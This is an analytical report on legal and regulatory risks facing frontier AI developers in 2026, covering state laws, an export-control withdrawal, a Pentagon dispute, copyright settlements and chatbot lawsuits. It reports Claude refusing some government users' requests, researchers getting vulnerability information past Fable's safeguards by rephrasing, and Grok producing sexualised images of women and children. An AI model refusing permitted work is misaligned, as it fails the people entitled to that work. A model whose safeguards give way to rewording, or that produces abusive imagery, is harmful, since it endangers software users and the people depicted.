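California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework describing the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set threshold. The state can fine them for failing to publish a framework or for breaking their own. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, as the trade publication The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

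Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which include every frontier model. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later.

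Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute, gives a sense of scale:

| Law | Largest fine | Time in which Anthropic earned as much |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

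The state fines hardly matter to shareholders of a company as large as Anthropic. Even 100 violations at $1 million each would cost it about 13 hours of revenue. Complying may cost more than the fines. Large companies often pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year, and if safety audits cost a similar amount, one audit in Illinois would cost more than several fines in New York.

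The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a fast-growing developer, it would be a smaller share of current revenue than the table suggests, because the Commission bases it on revenue from the previous financial year. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If a fifth of a developer's revenue came from the EU, for example, losing that market for 55 days would cost as much as the maximum fine.

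Rules can also hurt a company by holding it back while competitors elsewhere move ahead. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warns investors about this risk, and about future US rules that could stop it from serving customers linked to China. China might restrict access to American models in return.

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

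An online service usually does not know its customers' nationalities. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can also count as an export, so an export order can apply to a company's own staff. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, cites estimates that between 30% and 70% of Anthropic's employees are foreign. It warns that locking them out of the models would slow the company's research even after American customers regained access.

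The government's concern was national security. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises media reports that researchers at Amazon found they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable just by rephrasing a question. Amazon took this finding to the White House, and the order followed. Some reports said Amazon had told Anthropic first. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models, and analysts disagreed about its motives.

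There is a reasonable case for acting quickly if anyone can get around a model's safeguards by rewording a request, because a foreign intelligence service could do so on the day of release, while an ordinary rule takes months to write. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would reveal the same information without any workaround. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies used the same models to find flaws in their own software, and objected that the government had decided without any public process.

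The security benefit of withdrawing Fable for 19 days depends mainly on how much the model added to what attackers could already get from other models. If it added a lot, the withdrawal may have given software companies time to fix flaws. If it added little, the order cost Anthropic sales and left attackers with nearly the same tools.

Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter growth at 45%, and revenue for that quarter was first reported as $16.8 billion. These figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic's total revenue over the 19 days would have been about $2.4 billion, which is an upper limit on the sales it lost.

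Anthropic would have lost that much only if every customer had stopped paying for everything, but the order covered two models, and customers could switch to older ones. If the two models brought in 30% of revenue and customers moved two-thirds of that work to older Claude models, Anthropic would have lost about $240 million. Neither figure includes lost revenue from customers who left for good. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought that foreign customers in particular might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

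The upper limit is only 0.16% of Anthropic's value at its public offering, but investors can react to more than the immediate loss. In April 2025 Nvidia, which designs the processors that most developers use, announced that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China and expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Its shares fell about 7% the next day, while the Nasdaq Composite fell about 3%. The difference of four percentage points was worth roughly $110 billion, or 20 times the charge. Investors presumably expected Nvidia to lose Chinese sales for years.

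The length of the withdrawal was as hard to predict as the order itself. Linthicum expected the two sides to resolve their dispute within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. After two weeks, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, traders on the prediction market Polymarket saw only about a 30% chance that American customers would regain access to Fable by 1 July.

Anthropic tells investors that the government could take similar action again. Law360's *Anthropic Export Controls Stir Fear Of Unforeseen Sanctions* treats the order as a warning to the whole technology industry, partly because the government had given companies no general guidance.

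### Government access before release

In June 2026, the White House issued an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice.

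Both descriptions are partly right. A developer can legally refuse access or ignore a request to limit a release. But after the government forced a competitor to withdraw two models, OpenAI's board would have had good reason to think that refusing could be expensive. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so investors had little basis for estimating how long a review might delay a model.

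The cost of a review depends on when it happens. With the figures used earlier for a training pause, a 30-day wait would cost a developer about $550 million. If the government tests the model while the developer is still running its own tests, the review may cost nothing. It could even save money by preventing a withdrawal after release, when customers have already built on the model.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

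Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance, which the company refused to relax. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

The Pentagon relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an agency head must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency can then refuse to buy from the supplier and forbid its contractors to use the supplier in work for the agency. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand,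 but in urgent cases the agency can act first and hear from it later.

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on Claude to do what it needed. Anthropic trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. A commander who does not know whether a program will work during an operation has good reason to choose a different one.

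It is harder to say whether the 2018 act covers that problem. The act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the court's reading gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. The Pentagon could also have stopped buying Claude without the designation, which restricted the Pentagon's contractors as well.

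The courts have disagreed so far:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | A federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic. It found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment right to free speech. |
| 25 September | A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation by two votes to one. |
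| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |
| 20 November | The court had not yet decided whether to do so. |

Anthropic needed two cases because the 2018 act sends challenges to such designations directly to the D.C. Circuit, while the California court considered a parallel designation. The two courts also reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

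Anthropic could lose more business from other customers than from the government itself. Roytburg reports that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. An aerospace company that makes both fighter jets and airliners would also have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work, and might find it simpler to drop Claude altogether. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that customers might also delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic said in the litigation that it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses generously, because it was asking the court for urgent help.

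Other suppliers now face the same legal risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Most software companies limit how customers may use their products, and those that sell to the Pentagon now have to consider whether they could lose more than one contract by enforcing those limits.

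### Political backlash as a risk factor

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its positions on AI policy could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company does not name President Trump, who had called its chief executive a "perfect little angel" in a hostile post in September. Anthropic also says it has supported political groups and expects to continue doing so.

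The prospectus lists several ways officials could treat the company worse than its competitors. They could investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, pass it over for contracts or refuse visas to its staff. The prospectus also mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the chance that antitrust officials will object to the company's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

The warning about visas shows how a small government decision could matter. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that the government approved H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, for 219 people at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. The administration introduced a $100,000 fee on some of these visas, but a judge later blocked it. Paying the fee for all 219 would have cost Anthropic about $22 million, or three hours of third-quarter revenue.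 Losing these people would be much worse, since some may have rare skills.

Unequal treatment is hard to distinguish from ordinary enforcement. A government that acts first against the company with the most capable model may be responding to the model rather than the company, and one that drops a supplier over contract terms may just want different terms. In the same dispute, the California court found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit panel did not. To price the risk, investors need to know how often such actions will happen and how much each will cost, whatever the government's motive. There were two serious actions in the first half of 2026, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

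A developer can also lose money by being too close to a government. Its fortunes may change with the next election, and foreign customers may distrust it. SpaceX has unusually close ties to the US government because it launches satellites and astronauts for it. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) cites SpaceX's filing to show that such warnings are common among government contractors. SpaceX also has to deal with regulators over its chatbot, Grok. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, describes the company's disclosures about Grok as covering "a wide spectrum of legal and regulatory risk".

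### A ban on the product

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list of traits would cover systems already on the market.

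Supporters of a ban argue that companies should not build something that might kill everyone, and that no fine could deter a company from trying if success would make it the most valuable in the world. Opponents reply that a ban would give up large benefits and let developers in other countries take the lead.

A narrower law could also greatly harm shareholders. In November Casar said that banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would rule out what Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's core business plan. The company could keep selling its existing models, but much of its value reflects what investors expect future models to earn.

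Investors would probably receive no compensation if a government banned a frontier AI developer's product. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer complained that the state's new ban on alcohol had reduced the value of his brewery from $10,000 to $2,500. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a state may prohibit a use of property that it considers harmful to the public. Later decisions give owners better chances in some cases, especially when a regulation leaves land with no value. But a company that had warned of human extinction would have difficulty arguing that its product was harmless.

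### A takeover of the company

The US Constitution protects shareholders better if the government takes their property than if it bans their company's products. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for a taking, which usually means the market price. Porcaro argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) that this requirement may protect Anthropic's public shareholders much less than they expect.

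Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, with one vote per share. The government could take the whole company for $200 million, or take 51% of the shares for $102 million and still control it. At Anthropic, the government could take control for even less, because the trust and the co-founders' company hold nearly all the control through two special classes of shares. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that neither class has any economic rights.

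Porcaro thinks a court would put some value on control, but possibly far less than the company's market value. A 1910 Supreme Court ruling supports him. It held that compensation for a taking depends on what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained. If the government took a share that can never pay a dividend, the owner would lose little money, however useful the share might be to the government.

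Who gets paid would depend on what the government did:

| Government action | Who would probably receive compensation |
|---|---|
| Takes every share | All shareholders |
| Takes 51% of ordinary shares | Only the owners of those shares |
| Takes only the control shares | The trust and the co-founders' company |
| Bans the product | Nobody |

If the government took only the control shares and then put national security ahead of profit, the ordinary shares might lose a third of their value, or $500 billion at the offering price. Shareholders could sue, but they would still hold every share they had bought, and Anthropic had warned them that its trust might act against their financial interests. Porcaro thinks they would have a stronger claim if the government shut the company down.

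The president could not easily take over an AI developer without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress. A takeover might also fail in practice, because engineers could resign and competitors would then soon overtake the government's models. Porcaro himself considers a seizure unlikely in the near future.

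OpenAI and Meta also have this weakness. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26% of its stock but appoints the whole board, and Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares. Taking control of either company would cost more than taking Anthropic's two classes of share with no economic rights. Porcaro suggests that Anthropic's prospectus may omit the risk of a seizure, but Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks the prospectus describes.

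### What other industries face

Conventional software companies have long faced fines larger than those in the new state AI laws. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue, and in 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under it. The U.S. government can also close the American market to a software company. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States for fear that Russia could use it to spy on Americans. Kaspersky then closed its American business. American software companies have rarely had to worry about such an order from their own government.

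Regulators can shut down telecoms companies by revoking their licences, but the companies usually get more warning. In April 2020, the Federal Communications Commission asked China Telecom's American subsidiary to show why it should keep its authority to operate. The commission revoked that authority 18 months later and gave the company 60 days to stop. Telecoms also offer a precedent for a government takeover. In August 1918, with authority from Congress, the US government took control of the telephone network for a year, compensated the owners and then returned the network to them.

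Defence contractors are in the position most similar to Anthropic's. Lockheed Martin earns most of its revenue from the US government and needs permission to export its weapons. A contractor that breaks the rules can lose the right to bid for federal work, usually for no more than three years. But the Pentagon typically tells a contractor what to build and pays for much of the development, so investors in Lockheed Martin do not have to fear that the company will spend its own money on a product that nobody is then allowed to use.

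Frontier developers risk government intervention with each major model. A better model attracts more customers, but it may also be better at hacking or biology and therefore more likely to alarm a government. Telecoms companies, by contrast, do not usually put their licences at greater risk by improving call quality. Until governments publish the level of capability at which they will intervene, investors in a frontier developer cannot know whether its next technical advance will increase its revenue or lead a government to take its best product off the market.

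## Lawsuits and how their cost is accounted for

A lawsuit can run for ten years before a company pays any damages, whereas the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market almost overnight. In March 2016, a patent holder sued Twitter over its video products. A jury awarded $105 million in April 2025, and the court added $67 million in interest that November. SpaceX, which now owns Twitter (renamed X), was still appealing when it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) in June. While a case like this continues, accounting rules determine how much of the possible loss appears in the company's accounts.

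### When a company records a loss

Accountants call a possible future cost, such as losing a lawsuit, a loss contingency. The US standard for them, ASC 450-20, sorts material losses by how likely they are:

| Likelihood | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Probable (likely to happen) | Record the loss now if it can reasonably estimate the amount, and otherwise describe it |
| Reasonably possible (less than likely, but more than remote) | Describe it in the notes to the accounts, with an estimate or a statement that it cannot make one |
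| Remote (only a slight chance) | Generally nothing |

The amount a company records, called an accrual, reduces profit immediately, even if the company will not pay for years. The standard sets no percentage for "probable", though many accountants take it to mean a chance of at least 70%.

If a company expects to lose but can only estimate a range, it records the most likely amount. If no amount is more likely than another, it records the lowest. In that case, a company that expects to pay between $200 million and $900 million would record $200 million and disclose that it could lose up to $700 million more.

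Accruals can be a poor guide to the size of a company's legal risk. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of losing a $20 million case and a 10% chance of losing a $20 billion one. It would accrue $20 million for the first case and nothing for the second, although the second has an expected cost of $2 billion. An investor would learn about the larger case only from the notes and risk factors.

Companies also have a reason to say little about individual cases. If the accounts showed $300 million set aside for one lawsuit, the plaintiffs would know they could probably settle for at least that much. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, proposed more detailed disclosure in 2008 and 2010. Companies and lawyers objected, and the board dropped the project in 2012. Many companies still publish one total for all their cases.

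### Which lawsuits a company must describe

Item 103 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe material lawsuits that go beyond the routine litigation of their business. They must name the court and main parties, give the date the case began, and summarise the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. They must also disclose cases they know a government plans to bring. Since 2020 companies have been able to refer readers to another part of the filing instead of repeating the information. SpaceX refers readers to the notes to its accounts.

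Item 103 lets a company leave out a claim for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets, which are cash and anything it expects to turn into cash within a year. If all of the $131 billion that Anthropic held before its public offering counted as current assets, Item 103 would not require it to describe a claim of up to $13.1 billion. The accounting standard might still require it to disclose the claim.

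The 10% exception applies only when a lawsuit is mainly about damages. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and MZX Tech over the gas turbines that power SpaceX's Colossus II data centre, alleging that the turbines lacked permits required by the Clean Air Act. In May the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued. SpaceX described the case in its prospectus and said it would defend itself. Losing the electricity could cost its shareholders more than any damages.

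### Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement

In August 2024 Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. Anthropic argued that this was fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. To decide whether it applies, courts consider why someone copied a work, what kind of work it is, how much they copied and how the copying affects the market for the original.

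In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train models on scans of books it had bought, but that building a library of pirated books was not fair use, according to the law firm MBHB in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Deal*. He then let the three authors suing Anthropic represent other copyright owners, which expanded the case to nearly 500,000 books.

Anthropic agreed to settle that September, three months before the trial. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reports that the company would pay at least $1.5 billion plus interest. The court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* put this at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the first payments were expected to go out by 15 November, according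 to the official settlement site, *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

Anthropic could have lost much more at trial because copyright law lets owners claim statutory damages for each work without proving a loss. Banner Witcoff's *Biggest Public Copyright Settlement in History* gives the range as $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million pirated copies, but the settlement covered far fewer works, mainly because many copies were duplicates or lacked the required copyright registration.

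| Damages per work | 500,000 works | 7 million works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $375 million | $5.25 billion |
| $3,000 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion | $21 billion |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $15 billion | $210 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $75 billion | $1.05 trillion |

JD Supra's *Billions for Books* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged a risk of up to $1 trillion in damages, close to the highest figure in the table. Even the $75 billion for 500,000 works was about 40% of the company's value at the time. IPWatchdog's *Anthropic to Pay Largest Publicly Reported Copyright Settlement in History* (2025) reports that Judge Alsup had also refused to pause the case for an appeal. A company that loses at trial usually has to provide a bond to avoid paying while it appeals, and Anthropic had recently raised only $13 billion.

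Anthropic may have settled because it doubted it would win, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* (2025) suggests, but settling could have made sense even if it thought losing was unlikely. A 2% chance of a $75 billion award has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, the same as the settlement.

The settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue of $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, the company earned that much in about eight days. The same lawsuit might have bankrupted a developer whose revenue grew more slowly.

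Luke McDonagh, a legal scholar quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic settlement with authors may be the first domino to fall* (2025), said that Anthropic could have bought the 7 million books and trained on them lawfully. That would have avoided the claim for $140 million, assuming $20 per book, which is less than a tenth of the $1.5 billion settlement. MBHB asks whether the payment was in effect a research expense. Investors might say it was, given that the company has since reached a value of $1.5 trillion, while authors might conclude that the payment is too small to deter the next developer.

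The case also shows how suddenly a loss can appear in the accounts. Suppose a listed company in Anthropic's position had decided after the June ruling that it would probably lose over the pirated books. If it could not tell which amount between $375 million and $75 billion was most likely, it would have accrued $375 million. After settling in September, it would have had to raise that to $1.5 billion. If it had thought in June that it might still win, it would have recorded nothing until it settled.

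### Claims that a contract cannot cap

CrowdStrike's contracts capped the damages its customers could claim, but the authors who sued Anthropic had no contract with it, so no such cap applied. A customer also has to prove its loss, while an author who sells a book for $20 could receive up to $150,000 for an infringement without proving one.

If a software company caps each customer's damages at one year's fees, its total liability to customers can't exceed one year's revenue, as long as the caps hold. Statutory damages, by contrast, grow with the number of works copied, so a developer with no revenue that copies millions of books in its first year can owe more than it will ever earn.

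Statutory damages are useful because copying might otherwise go unpunished. One pirated copy costs an author a few dollars, and few people would sue over that. Critics reply that the sums make more sense for one song or book than for half a million. Judges and juries have wide discretion within the range. The Constitution limits awards that are wholly out of proportion to the offence, but courts rarely overturn statutory damages on that ground.

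### Fair use after the settlement

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), the settlement concerned how Anthropic acquired and kept pirated books. It did not decide whether AI training is fair use, and claims about what models produce also remain unresolved. A model that repeats long passages of a song or article could infringe copyright even if its training was lawful.

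Two days after Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case. He said the authors had not produced enough evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. But he also said training on copyrighted work without permission will often be illegal, because models can flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that argument and compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write.

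On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair-use defence by ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of court cases to train a competing legal search tool. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so developers can still argue that their own training is fair use. The ruling is more worrying for a developer whose model competes directly with the work it was trained on, such as a news chatbot trained on newspapers.

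The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers, including the New York Times, against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). The Times wants billions of dollars in damages and has asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. If the court granted that order, OpenAI could lose the future revenue from those models in addition to the damages.

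Music publishers have also sued Anthropic, first in October 2023 over about 500 works. In January 2026 they filed another suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs and could lead to over $3 billion in statutory damages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That amount equals about 16 days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Concord Music Group's *Anthropic complaint* (2026) also names the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another co-founder, Benjamin Mann, as defendants.

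In a separate complaint, the music company BMG (2026) accuses Anthropic of sharing pirated works as well as downloading them. Anthropic allegedly used torrenting, in which a computer usually sends parts of a file to other users while it downloads the rest. Even if a court ruled that copying for training was fair use, Anthropic might need another defence for distributing the files.

Anthropic tells investors that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training, and that it believes in good faith its conduct is fair use. The newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*. A company that expects to win would normally accrue nothing for such claims, however large.

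### Injury and consumer-protection suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused. In one, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that Raine had broken its terms by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

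Families in such cases often argue that a chatbot is a defective product. In many states, a manufacturer can be liable for an unsafe design even if it took reasonable care. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the death of a 14-year-old. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had ruled on the theory.

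A family suing over a death must prove that the chatbot caused it, which is difficult if the person was already in distress. But the economic loss rule does not apply to a death, and a court might not let a company enforce a damage cap against a child or a bereaved parent. OpenAI could afford several awards of tens of millions of dollars. The larger risks for its investors are that many families might sue and that the company might have to change a product people like partly because it is agreeable and always available.

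State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

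Under consumer-protection laws, a state can often win penalties for misleading claims without proving that the claims injured anyone. Courts may count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2020 a California judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants and imposed $1,250 for each, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. A chatbot company communicates with far more people, so a court's method of counting violations could affect the total more than the penalty for each one.

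State lawsuits can also accumulate, so an investor should not judge the risk only from the first few claims. Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and four years later 46 other states and the largest cigarette companies agreed to a settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years. Nine states are far fewer than 46, though, and nobody yet knows how often chatbots cause serious harm or prevent it, whereas scientists had decades of evidence that smoking killed people.

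As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to tell the public how much it has accrued for any of these cases.

### Grok's less filtered modes and SpaceX's accrual

SpaceX sells features that it knows will increase its legal risk. In its prospectus, it warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit, exploitative or abusive material, and that it could face regulatory action and lose users or advertisers. In March 2026 Elon Musk said that Grok's image tool should allow whatever an R-rated film does, as PC Gamer reports in *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. SpaceX could remove the modes, but some users choose Grok because of them.

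Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children in late 2025 and early 2026. One group of researchers estimated the total at about 3 million, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). xAI added restrictions in January, but journalists found that Grok still made such images. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok.

SpaceX describes three lawsuits over the images, filed between January and March 2026. Two are proposed class actions that include claims of negligence and invasion of privacy, and the city of Baltimore filed the third. SpaceX says it will defend itself vigorously. Oregon and Virginia have since sued, according to CFi.CN's *SpaceX遭两州起诉 AI业务1.7万亿估值面临考验* (2026). X might normally rely on Section 230, but the plaintiffs can argue that Grok made these images itself.

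Federal law allows victims of certain sexual offences against children to claim $150,000 each without proving the size of their loss. If a hypothetical 10,000 people won such claims against SpaceX, it would owe $1.5 billion.

SpaceX publishes one accrual for all its probable litigation losses, most recently $354 million (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026).

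| Date | Accrual |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $530 million |
| 31 March 2026 | $399 million |
| 30 June 2026 | $354 million |

The dates suggest that SpaceX set aside little of this money for the lawsuits over Grok's images, though news coverage could easily leave the impression that it was all for Grok. SpaceX does not divide the total by case. The first of the three lawsuits began on 23 January, after the date of the $530 million figure. The company could still have included an amount for Grok, because many of the images were already online in December and it did not finish those accounts until 30 March. But the accrual fell by $131 million in the quarter when all three cases began, although payments in older cases could have hidden a new accrual for Grok.

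Older cases could also explain much of the $530 million. The patent award and interest came to $172 million. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X and related parties €120 million (about $140 million) under its rules for online platforms. If SpaceX accrued both in full, they made up nearly 60% of the total. The company is challenging both, so it may have recorded less.

The accrual also leaves out losses that SpaceX considers less likely or cannot estimate. For example, a Dutch foundation that claims to represent 11 million people alleges that an advertising service owned by Twitter misused their data. It wants €250 to €2,500 per person, or €2.75 billion to €27.5 billion in total. Even the lower total is more than five times SpaceX's largest accrual, but a payment on that scale looks unlikely because a court declined in February 2026 to let the case proceed as a class action.

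The accrual does not cover lost business either. SpaceX warns that investigations could lead to it losing access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", and that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores. Its revenue was $14.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to CFi.CN, so the June accrual equals little more than two days of revenue. Losing a large market for a few months could cost far more than the accrual.

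### The antitrust suit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

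The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable limits to competition. A developer may slow down on its own, even in response to a competitor's slowdown. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need more than similar behaviour to show an agreement. The subscribers can point to the leaders' statements, but publicly favouring a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to one. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, which could suggest he thought the law did not yet allow an agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

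If the subscribers proved an agreement, the companies could not defend it only by arguing that it was good for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies might reply that a joint safety standard is different from a ban on price competition, and courts allow many industry standards.

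Losing could be expensive because antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their proven damages. Suppose 40 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them. Their loss is $480 million a year, and the companies would owe $1.44 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company, which could not make the others pay a share. But the subscribers would first have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, which is hard to measure.

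The lawsuit could affect safety even if it fails, because lawyers may advise developers not to discuss a joint pause. The US Chamber of Commerce reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most antitrust experts who answered its question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### How one ruling affects other developers

A court decision about another industry can change what an AI developer owes. In 2019 a jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay music companies $1 billion, almost $100,000 per song, because its customers had shared 10,017 pirated songs. An appeals court threw out the amount in 2024, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Cox was not liable for its customers' infringement.

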